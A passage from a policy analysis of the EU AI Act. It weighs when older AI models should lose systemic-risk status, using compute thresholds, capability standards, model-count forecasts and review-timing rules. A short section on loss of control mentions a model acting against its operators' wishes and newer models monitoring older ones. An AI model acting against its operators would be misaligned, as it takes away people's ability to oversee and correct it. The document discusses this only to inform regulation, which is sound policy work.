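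The exit rule treats similar models differently. If GPT-5 were above a threshold, it would keep the extra duties. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same on Epoch's index but used slightly too little compute for the presumption, so it might never have had those duties. The Commission could designate DeepSeek-V4-Pro as well, but designating every equally capable newcomer would bring back the growing workload that worries Bernardi and colleagues.

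Some critics of fixed-level controls are arguing against heavier measures than the EU's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points to nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls restrictions on capabilities a blunt tool because they apply long before the harm and cannot account for what a user does with a model's output. Systemic-risk status does not in itself stop anyone from using a model, so these objections are weaker against keeping the status than against a ban.

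Proportionality is a better argument for ending a model's systemic-risk status. Carey criticises the Act for sorting general-purpose models into only two groups, with or without systemic risk, and so abandoning the proportionality central to risk-based regulation. A model far behind the frontier that keeps the status has the same list of duties as the leading model. But the Act requires risk measures for these models to reflect the severity and probability of the risks, so a provider can argue for a lighter assessment of an old model without ending its status.

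The best practical reason for a relative standard is that new dangers usually appear first in the newest models. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which showed previously unknown abilities in mathematics and coding. Nobody can set a threshold for an unidentified danger, so a model's rank is the best warning sign available at launch. After a model has been in public use for three years, people know much more about what it can do, and this reason for watching it weakens.

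### The case for absolute capability

If criminals use an old model to shut down a hospital's computers, the existence of stronger models does not reduce the harm to patients. Someone who favors judging models by rank can reply that the criminals would otherwise have used another model, but that depends on which other models they could get, and a model's rank is weak evidence of that.

A relative standard also shortens supervision when progress speeds up. If the margin is m points and the frontier rises by v points a year, a model that launches at the frontier keeps the status for about

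time with the status = m / v

With a ten-point margin, a model would keep its systemic-risk status for about eight months at the recent pace of progress. If the frontier rose twice as fast, providers would owe the duties on each model for only four months, while hospitals and companies would have more new dangers to prepare for in the same period.

A company could also end the duties on its own older model by launching a much better one. This probably gives it little reason to race, since the new model would carry the same duties and the savings are small compared with the cost of training. The larger problem is that every launch that raises the frontier also helps to release every other company's older models, even if no company intends this. The duties on older models therefore end sooner when the industry moves faster.

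Under an absolute standard, a company can end the duties early only by making a model less dangerous, for instance by removing its knowledge of how to modify viruses. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing virology from a model may also hinder students and scientists who work on diseases.

The main weakness of an absolute standard is that someone has to set the threshold, and the Act doesn't. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, but warns that they would face difficult trade-offs between harms, benefits and the cost of prevention. It also warns that fixed risk limits may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

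### Better models and better defences

The harm a model can do also depends on how well prepared everyone else is. Let K(t) be the level of capability at which a model makes serious harm likely, given the defences at time t. A relative standard compares the model's capability C with the frontier F(t). An absolute standard compares C with a value of K set in the past. But the present danger depends on C and the present K(t).

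F(t) rises whenever a company launches a better model. K(t) rises only when people improve their defences, and it can fall if, for example, someone finds a technique that makes existing models better at hacking. If K(t) keeps pace with F(t), an overtaken model soon becomes less dangerous, and its rank is a reasonable guide to its risk. If K(t) barely moves, a model can fall forty points behind and still be about as dangerous as it was at launch.

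Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean improving society's defences, and they distinguish between avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. In phishing, for example, criminals send deceptive messages to get into a company's systems. The company could limit the harm without a newer model by making its employees' contact details harder to find, training staff to recognise the messages, and putting false documents on its servers so that thieves cannot trust what they steal.

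Toner wants governments to do this work during the adaptation buffer, the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. They can lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread of new abilities or forecasting them earlier. Toner concedes this may fail if AI advances very fast, if several threats arrive together, or if the operators of power grids and similar systems can't change their security practices in time. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects.

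The Commission therefore can't assume that an old model has become safe with time. A provider that argues that society has adapted to its model should have to show which defences have improved since launch and who now has them. This evidence will be more conclusive in some fields than in others.

### Cyberattack

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix it do not. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a contest to find such flaws. The number of zero-days that the attacker can expect to end up with is

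min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of flaws in the software, and A and D are the attacker's and the defender's effort, measured in expected discoveries. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second part is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw.

Suppose the software has 100 flaws. If both sides find 10, the attacker ends up with 9 zero-days. If both find 50, the attacker has 25, and if both find 90, the attacker is back to 9. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws.

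Now suppose that the attacker uses an overtaken model that finds 30 of the 100 flaws.

| What the defender does | Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 |
| Uses an equally old model | 30 | 21 |
| Uses a much newer model | 80 | 6 |

The attacker's model and its distance from the frontier are the same in every row. A supporter of judging models by rank can point to the last row, where defenders' better models have removed most of the danger. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that this result assumes companies will invest in defence. If they don't, an attacker who makes some effort has the advantage.

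Some of Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplifications favour the defender. In their model, a flaw stops being a zero-day as soon as the defender finds it, and no new flaws appear. In practice, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited that delay. But Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides used similar automated tools, they might find many of the same flaws, which would leave the attacker fewer to exploit.

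Cyber harm therefore depends largely on the gap between the attacker's tools and the defences that victims have in place. A large software company may be in the last row of the table while a small clinic is in the first. Access to the best models is also uneven. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit access to GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber tools, so many defenders cannot use the full abilities of the best models.

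*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side has the advantage, partly because "advantage" can mean the extent of damage, the difficulty of an attack or the incentive to start a conflict. Whichever side has it, the goal is to help defence. So the practical question for an overtaken model is what the extra duties still do for defenders. Incident reports can warn them about new methods of attack. The duty to protect the model from theft does little once attackers can download an equally capable one.

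### Biological and chemical weapons

A company can copy a software fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people one by one. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

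Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their treatment of missile defence suggests why biology may differ from software. If A attacking missiles face D defensive ones, spread evenly, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If each defensive missile has a 50% chance of stopping its target, and every attacking missile that isn't stopped hits, then ten attacking missiles against twenty defensive ones lead to 2.5 hits on average. Doubling both sides leads to five. More effort on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the defender probably can't block every path to the target.

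Biology may be closer to missile defence, since nobody can prepare a separate treatment for every possible agent. Measures that work against many agents would help the defender more. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and research on broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* points out that governments also restrict many chemical weapon ingredients. All of these measures raise K(t), but slowly, and the launch of a better AI model does not put any of them in place.

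A fixed threshold suits this field best. A relative standard could end a model's systemic-risk status simply because newer models give more help with a weapon, even if the older model's help is still useful. The threshold's value depends on the provider's control over the model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that this control ends once a model runs on local hardware. The extra duties on an old closed model are therefore most valuable while no downloadable model can match it in this field.

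### Persuasion

Bernardi and colleagues judged in 2024 that leading models were already about as persuasive as people. Newer models have overtaken those models without making them less persuasive. Whether a model's rank matters depends on how people use it. Two election campaigns compete for the same voters, so a campaign with a weaker model may gain nothing from it if its opponent has a better one. A fraudster who imitates a relative's voice faces no such competition and only has to convince one person.

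Newer models help the targets of persuasion only if somebody uses them, for instance when a social media company runs them to detect faked videos. Several of the defences that Bernardi and colleagues list, such as laws against election interference and checks that an account belongs to a real person, need no advanced model. In extreme cases, a government can rerun an election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

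An absolute standard is hard to apply to election manipulation because it is unclear what level of persuasive skill would be too much. The number of people who use the model is probably a better guide than either an absolute or a relative standard, since the possible damage to an election grows with it.

### Loss of control

A relative standard suits the danger of losing control of a model better than it suits the danger of weapons. A capable model might act against its operators' wishes, and they might be unable to stop it. Operators can use newer models to monitor an older one, so this danger should shrink as monitoring improves, provided that somebody does the monitoring. Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument for adaptation. People have long experience of criminals using new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves, which is a good reason to concentrate on the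 newest models.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control that nobody intends. Companies, governments and armed forces hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until people can no longer supervise those decisions effectively. An overtaken model can contribute to this for years if enough organisations have built it into their work. How widely it is used matters more than its rank or test scores. The defences are mostly rules about its use, such as requiring a person to approve high-stakes decisions.

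### A combined test

Because no single standard suits every field, the Commission could require evidence of several kinds. One option is to release a model only if it meets three conditions:

- it is well behind the frontier, both overall and in each dangerous field;
- substitutes of equal ability are at least as easy to get and use;
- it is below every fixed capability threshold.

Requiring a model to be behind the frontier protects against dangers nobody has identified yet, while the thresholds protect against known dangers that outlast a model's lead. The substitutes condition adds the least, because a model below every threshold has little dangerous ability to replace. It matters mainly in fields without an agreed threshold, such as persuasion. None of the three conditions measures a model's reach, so the Commission would have to check reach separately.

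A test with more conditions wrongly releases fewer models and wrongly retains more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 overtaken models apply for release and 20 of them are still dangerous enough to need the duties. The rank condition clears 60% of the dangerous models and 90% of the others. The corresponding figures are 40% and 80% for the substitutes condition, and 10% and 85% for the threshold condition. If the errors are independent, the results are as follows.

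| Test | Dangerous models wrongly released (of 20) | Other models wrongly retained (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alone | 12 | 8 |
| Thresholds alone | 2 | 12 |
| Combined | about 0.5 | about 31 |

In this example, replacing rank with thresholds prevents 10 wrong releases but causes 4 more wrong retentions. Adding the other two conditions prevents another 1.5 wrong releases but causes 19 more wrong retentions. The combined test is therefore better than thresholds alone only if a wrong release does at least 12 or 13 times as much damage as a wrong retention.

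That is plausible for a model that might help with a biological weapon. It is less plausible for a small company whose only model with the status has never shown a dangerous ability, since wrongly keeping the status could cost the company a large part of its safety budget.

The table probably overstates how many mistakes the extra conditions in the combined test would catch, because it assumes that errors on each condition are independent. If evaluators use poor tools, a dangerous model may appear both far behind newer models and below the thresholds.

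A version that takes less work to apply would use two fixed thresholds. UK nuclear regulation, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes it, treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The Commission could likewise keep the status for every model above an upper capability threshold and remove it from every overtaken model clearly below a lower one, examining substitutes and defences only for the models in between. Fewer harmless models would have to pass every check, though the Commission would have to defend two thresholds instead of one.

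### GPT-4 and GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-4 is about 41 points behind GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, which is far outside any reasonable margin, and stronger open-weight models are available. GPT-4 is not known to meet any severe threshold, but OpenAI launched it in March 2023, before the large developers began to use such thresholds. A retest with current tools could therefore show that it meets one, although the gains that AISI and others have measured for older models make that unlikely.

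GPT-5.3-Codex is a harder case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the OpenAI models on either side of GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 154 and 156 on Epoch's index. If GPT-5.3-Codex falls between them, it is roughly ten to thirteen points behind Astra, only just outside a ten-point margin. How far it trails Astra in cybersecurity matters more, but OpenAI's levels are too broad to measure that gap, since the much later GPT-5.6 Sol is also rated High.

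Attackers may already have an equal substitute for GPT-5.3-Codex. Going by the lag Epoch measured, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 is about as capable in cybersecurity as closed models slightly newer than GPT-5.3-Codex. This comparison is indirect, and open-weight models have trailed further on attacks on whole networks.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Relative standard | Release | Probably release; distance in cybersecurity unknown |
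| Absolute standard | Release, unless a retest finds a dangerous ability | Keep; whether it truly reaches High is unknown |
| Combined test | Release on the same condition; substitutes in each dangerous field unknown | Keep |
| Reach in the EU | Unknown | Unknown |

All three tests give the same result for GPT-4, so the Commission could lift its systemic-risk status without choosing between them, if the provider supplied a retest and figures on how much the model is still used. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the outcome depends on the standard. A supporter of the rank standard would say that the duties protect nobody once attackers can download GLM-5.3. A supporter of the absolute-capability standard would answer that many companies still can't withstand an attack at that level, and that criminals may find a hosted model easier to use than one they have to run themselves.

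Keeping the status for GPT-5.3-Codex adds relatively little to OpenAI's burden, because the company needs the same kinds of safeguards for Astra. The model's rating is precautionary, so new evaluations could change the result. If they put the model clearly below High, it would lose the status under the absolute standard. It would also lose it under the combined test if the evaluations confirmed its distance from the frontier and the substitutes. If they put it at High or were inconclusive, OpenAI would have to argue that defences had improved enough since February 2026 to justify a higher threshold.

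## Changing the threshold for all models instead

Reviewing models one at a time takes a lot of evidence, and the Act has no clear procedure for reviewing a model that has its status because of the compute presumption. The Commission could avoid both problems by changing the presumption. If it raised the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover GPT-4, and OpenAI would not have to request a review. But it would also stop covering GPT-5, which is far more capable.

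### The power to change the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Paragraph 1 contains no number, so 10^25 is the only figure to amend. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold" and says it should change over time.

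The word "shall" makes this a duty, and the European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". But the Act sets no review date and does not define when a change becomes necessary, so in practice the Commission decides when to make one.

A delegated act is quicker than an amendment to the Act. It does not need approval from the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, but either can block it within three months, or six if they extend the period. The European Commission has said it could change the figure, introduce additional thresholds, or both. Under the recital, a threshold could also take into account how a provider will place the model on the market or how many users it may affect.

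As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted any such act. Its published version of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has a threshold of 10^25.

Governments have pressed for a change since before the duties began. According to MLex, a news service that covers regulation, France asked the Commission to urgently review the threshold and the criteria and indicators for the systemic-risk class. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. He also reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. If providers could still use that mechanism after launch, those whose models had been overtaken would have the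 procedure they now lack.

The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

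The scientific panel could advise on a new threshold, but it seems to have started with other topics. At its meeting on 23 November 2026, it discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office also invited members to propose topics, so the threshold could still come up.

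### Why the threshold could go up or down

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended compute thresholds when the largest known training runs were about a tenth the size of today's. It too proposed using compute only as a first filter, then using evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. Compute suits this purpose partly because an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it.

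They would let regulators require some safeguards as a precaution based on compute alone, but want these to be removable later if they prove unnecessary. Under the AI Act, a provider can argue that they are unnecessary only at notification.

Heim and Koessler do not think it is obvious whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same compute, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts increasingly dangerous models, which is a reason to lower it. One reason to raise it is that the models just above the threshold may turn out to pose little risk. Another is that smaller companies begin to cross it as training gets cheaper, which makes the duties more burdensome and supervision more costly. They also list the number and ability of malicious users and society's capacity to cope with attacks, either of which could justify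 a change in either direction.

Recital 111 has the same tension. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of changes that the threshold should reflect. Algorithmic improvements let developers train more capable models with 10^25 FLOP, while more efficient hardware makes training runs of that size more common. A comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons described both developments, saying that many models were probably above the threshold and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

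Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to sixfold a year, so after a year a developer needs only a third to a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability. A threshold that followed either trend would have had three years to move since EU negotiators agreed the Act in December 2023.

| What the threshold is meant to hold constant | Yearly change | Threshold after three years (FLOP) |
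|---|---|---|
| Distance from the largest training run | × 4 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Nothing (the present rule) | none | 10^25 |
| Capability, if efficiency triples each year | ÷ 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Capability, if efficiency rises sixfold each year | ÷ 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The highest figure is at least 1,700 times the others that moved. The lowest is below 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose. A threshold that held capability constant would therefore now cover a very large number of small developers. Few people propose that, but a supporter of the absolute standard can fairly point out that raising the threshold moves it away from the level of ability that worried legislators in 2023.

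For an overtaken model, only pressure to raise the threshold matters, because lowering it would never release a model from systemic-risk status. Algorithmic progress still helps the provider indirectly, because the model was trained with older methods and its compute now overstates its capabilities relative to newer models.

Heim and Koessler mention that effective compute corrects for this by adjusting the number of operations for the quality of the methods. They consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. They prefer to add other measures to the threshold, particularly capability evaluations, to catch the most capable models, and user numbers, to catch the most widely used. Neither is available early enough to replace compute as the first filter, but both are available for a model that has been on the market for two years.

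Heim and Koessler would also count only the compute used in the main training run, whereas the EU's total includes fine-tuning and other work done afterward. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and the largest increase they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. Developers have since put far more compute into this later stage, so leaving it out would now put some models below the threshold that are above it under the EU's method.

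### How many models a fixed threshold would cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many by dividing the total computing available for AI among models of different sizes.

They estimated the growth of total computing from two rates. Training compute in Epoch's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a more detailed forecast based on chip production and spending gave 3.4-fold. They gave the second rate three times the weight of the first, a choice they call subjective, and got about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of this computing would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to running models and to research.

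Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among large and small models. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and another 8.6% went to models between ten and a hundred times smaller. The pattern was similar in earlier years, so they assumed it would continue. They also had to assume what share of a year's training compute the largest model takes. Past shares varied widely, so they drew the share at random, starting from a range of 5% to 50%, and adjusted the forecast to account for more companies training at the largest scale.

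| | April 2025 | By the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The growth follows from a regularity in the data. If models ten times larger get about ten times as much compute in total, there are roughly as many of them as there are of the smaller ones. Each tenfold step in size therefore contains a similar number of new models each year, and Kumar and Manning's forecast for the top step is about 15. A simplified version of their model is then

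new models above the threshold each year = 15 × log₁₀(largest run / threshold)

Suppose the largest training run in the first year uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest run then grows 4.1-fold a year. The starting figure is Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

| | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 25 | 10 |
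| Year 2 | 2 × 10^27 | 35 | 20 |
| Year 3 | 8 × 10^27 | 44 | 29 |

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, removes about 15 new models from each year's total, but the total keeps rising. At this rate of growth, the higher threshold covers as many models as the lower one did about 20 months earlier. A single increase would give the AI Office less than two years of relief before the Commission faced the same decision again.

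These forecasts have errors in both directions. Epoch's database includes only notable models, so it misses many smaller ones. Some of the models in it will never reach the EU market, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. The forecasts also leave out firms that could become providers by modifying existing models. The largest uncertainty is probably whether developers will keep doing larger training runs, which OpenAI apparently did not do with GPT-5.

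### A threshold tied to the largest model

Kumar and Manning also studied what they call frontier-connected thresholds, which move automatically with the largest training run to date. The rule covers every model within a set number of orders of magnitude of that run. With a band of one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, they forecast a median of 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number stays roughly level because the threshold rises as the largest training run grows.

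The table applies the bands to four models, using Epoch's estimates and taking Grok 4 as the largest run.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Times smaller than Grok 4 | Orders of magnitude below | Narrowest band that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.3 | 0.12 | half |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7.6 | 0.88 | one |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 24 | 1.38 | one and a half |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 52 | 1.71 | none |

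GPT-4 is outside a band of one order of magnitude and just inside a band of one and a half. It left the narrower band in February 2025 at the latest, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. That is five months later than it would have lost its status under a ten-point margin on Epoch's index. It would leave the wider band once any developer trained a model with more than 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a third more than Grok 4 used, and someone may well have done so already.

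Applying the rule to GPT-4 goes further than Kumar and Manning did. They counted newly released models by comparing them with the largest training run at the time, and did not propose that a model should leave the class when a bigger one appeared. A regulator could use their rule only to decide which models enter the class, and GPT-4 would then keep its status permanently.

If the rule also decided when models leave the class, the class would be small, which is the main attraction for an AI Office with few staff. With the largest run growing 4.1-fold a year, a model that matched it at launch would stay within one order of magnitude of it for about 20 months, and a model that launched at a third of its size would stay for about ten. If ten months were typical, 15 new models a year would give a class of about a dozen at any time. Under the fixed threshold, the class could reach 165 by the end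 of 2028 if no model ever left it.

The bands also don't account for algorithmic progress. GPT-4 and Grok 4 came out 28 months apart. If efficiency tripled each year in between, Grok 4's effective compute was about 300 times GPT-4's, compared with 24 times for raw compute. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the ratio was about 1,600. GPT-4 would then be between 2.5 and 3.2 orders of magnitude behind, outside all three bands. A provider arguing for release would prefer to use effective compute, but the result varies fivefold depending on the rate of efficiency growth, which is not settled.

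If the threshold were tied to the frontier, one company could remove most models from the class by training a single enormous model, even a disappointing one. Providers also couldn't work out whether their own models were above the threshold, because competitors rarely publish their compute. The Commission could calculate the threshold, since it receives the figures in notifications, and publish it without naming the model behind it.

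It is unclear whether Article 51(3) allows the Commission to replace the number with a formula. The article lets it "amend" a threshold that the legislators wrote as a number, but a court might accept a self-adjusting threshold because it would reflect the state of the art almost by definition. The Commission could avoid the question by applying the formula once a year and adopting the result as an ordinary figure, though each change would then need its own delegated act.

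### What an increase to 10^26 would do to older models

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as some industry lobbyists have asked, would remove the presumption from every model between the old threshold and the new one, without anyone checking what those models can do. GPT-5 would lose the presumption, while the weaker GPT-4.5 would keep it. A model that its provider has rated as dangerous could lose it too. If GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity, had taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train (an invented figure), it would lose the presumption on the same day as GPT-4.

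A model that lost the presumption could still keep its systemic-risk status, because Article 51(1)(a) covers any model that has high-impact capabilities. A model that is still among the most advanced would remain in the class whatever its compute, but its provider would probably have no duty to report it. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that a provider must notify it only for crossing the compute threshold or substantially modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities, unless a delegated act adds other triggers. The Commission would have to find the remaining models itself and prove that they belong in the class, whereas now the provider has to prove that they don't.

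It is also uncertain when the duties would end for a model that already has the status. If the status lapses once a model no longer meets the condition, the provider of an older model below the new threshold could stop performing the duties when that threshold took effect. If the status lasts for the model's whole lifecycle, raising the threshold might help only the providers of later models. One sentence in the delegated act could settle this, and providers would probably want it settled before they stopped their evaluations.

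The Commission could combine a higher threshold with designations. Before the new threshold took effect, the Commission would review the models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and designate those that are still dangerous or very widely used. The providers of those models would gain the right to request reassessment, which they don't have now.

The work would be manageable if the Commission did it soon. Kumar and Manning's figures imply that about 28 public models were between the two thresholds in April 2025, not all of them on the EU market. By the end of 2028 the number could exceed 80. Many would be easy cases, such as models that have few users and are far behind open-weight ones. The Commission could leave those alone without writing a decision.

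A delegated act could also add a second indicator, so that the presumption applies only to models that are above 10^25 FLOP and within a set distance of the leading models on recognised benchmarks. This is a form of the relative standard and has the same weakness. The Commission would also have to show that its power to "supplement" benchmarks allows it to narrow the presumption as well as widen it.

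### How American rules handle the same problem

American lawmakers have mostly started with a higher threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, uses the same figure, and so does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. These rules therefore never covered models such as GPT-4, and neither state has had to decide when to stop covering them.

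California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, including the definition of a frontier model, which contains the threshold. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself but has no fixed date for considering it. The Commission could announce an annual review without any change to the Act, and publish its reasons each time it left the threshold alone.

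In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued an export rule with a threshold that would move with open-weight models. The AI Diffusion Framework controlled the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements applied, so the exemption was never tested in practice.

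For the AI Act, such a rule would resemble the substitutes condition of the combined test. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, it would release most models from systemic-risk status within a year. The outcome depends heavily on how the regulator measures power. If the rule compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would release GPT-4 if it measured capability but not if it measured compute.

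US export controls on supercomputers provide a longer record of raising a threshold. From the 1990s the government restricted exports of computers above a set processing speed to countries such as China and Russia, and it raised the limit repeatedly as ordinary machines reached it. In January 2001 it raised the limit from 28,000 to 85,000 million theoretical operations per second, and a year later to 190,000. Each increase freed every machine below the new limit, including those already on sale, much as a higher compute threshold would free older models.

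The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded in 2002 that the government had not analysed the latest increase in the threshold thoroughly enough to justify it. The main argument for the increase was that such computers were becoming widely available, which does not show what a foreign military could do with them. Speed was at least a reasonable thing to regulate, since it largely determines what a computer can calculate. Training compute is a much looser guide to what an AI model can do, so the Commission would have more reason than the US regulators had to look at the models between the two thresholds before raising the lower one.

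## Setting the review date and the duties that remain

A higher compute threshold would release many models at once. If the Commission instead reviews models one at a time, it must choose when to review each, because the AI Act sets no date. Article 52 only lets the provider of a designated model ask for reassessment, and the Commission may decline. Different timing rules give different results when the Commission does nothing, so the choice of rule can decide a case by itself. The Commission may often do nothing, because it has few staff and the class of models is growing.

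### Four timing rules

A sunset clause ends the status on a set date unless the Commission renews it. Under a fixed review period, the Commission must examine the model by a set date, but the status continues until the Commission removes it. A review can also begin at the provider's request or after a change, such as when the provider releases a major update or reports a serious incident.

| Rule | Who has to make the case | If the Commission does nothing | How it goes wrong |
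|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The Commission, to renew | The status ends | A dangerous model leaves because staff were busy |
| Fixed review period | The Commission, for whatever it decides | The status continues | Reviews come late or become a formality |
| Provider's request | The provider | The status continues | The provider picks the moment and the evidence, or never asks |
| Event | The provider, after an update or incident | The model keeps whatever status it had | Slow changes never set it off |

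Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 models come due for review each year, that three of them are still dangerous enough to need the duties, and that the AI Office can review only ten. Under a sunset clause, the five unreviewed models lose their systemic-risk status, and on average one of them is dangerous. With fixed reviews, the same five keep it, and on average four of them are harmless. Fixed reviews are better if one wrong release does more than four times as much damage as one wrong retention.

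The default could therefore differ between models. A sunset clause does little harm for a model that has the status only because of its training compute and has never come near a capability threshold. If a provider has rated its model as dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, the status should continue until someone has reviewed it.

Under a sunset clause, the provider also gains nothing by sharing evidence about its model, because the status ends by default. Yet the provider has the best evidence, so the rule would have to pause the countdown to expiry until the provider had delivered fresh test results and user figures.

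Review on request has the opposite weakness: a provider can send strong evidence and get no answer. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates the largest digital platforms, gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a company once it has complete information. The same limit applies when the Commission rejects a company's objections without a fuller investigation. The AI Act has no such deadline, but the Commission could commit to one in its guidelines.

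A company can still succeed when it bears the burden of proof. The Digital Markets Act lets companies contest a designation under a provision worded almost the same as Article 52(2) of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied the first review of that law, the Commission had received 15 objections. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated five further. The successful objections included those for Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com, email services built on open standards. In a case brought by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, the EU's General Court upheld the way the Commission allocates the burden of proof. ByteDance has appealed, and the final judgment will probably influence how the Commission treats objections under the AI Act too.

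A review triggered by an event works best when the event is easy to recognise. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess risks before they introduce features "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, which leaves room for argument. It also requires the Commission to adjust the law's user threshold if the EU's population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, which is much harder to dispute. A rule for AI models could use a similar numerical trigger, such as a gain of ten points on a recognised index.

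Nothing in Article 52 appears to stop the Commission from writing a review date into each designation. For models that have the status through the compute presumption, it could review its whole list of systemic-risk models once a year, since it already has to keep that list up to date. Ending those models' status automatically on a set date would probably require a change to the Act.

### Six months, a year or three years

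If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, then after n months it has grown by a factor of

2^(n/4)

The table compares that pace with a slower doubling time of seven months and with the frontier's recent rise of 14 to 16 points a year on Epoch's index.

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Rise on Epoch's index |
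|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 7 to 8 points |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times | 14 to 16 points |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times | 28 to 32 points |
| 3 years | 512 times | 35 times | 42 to 48 points |

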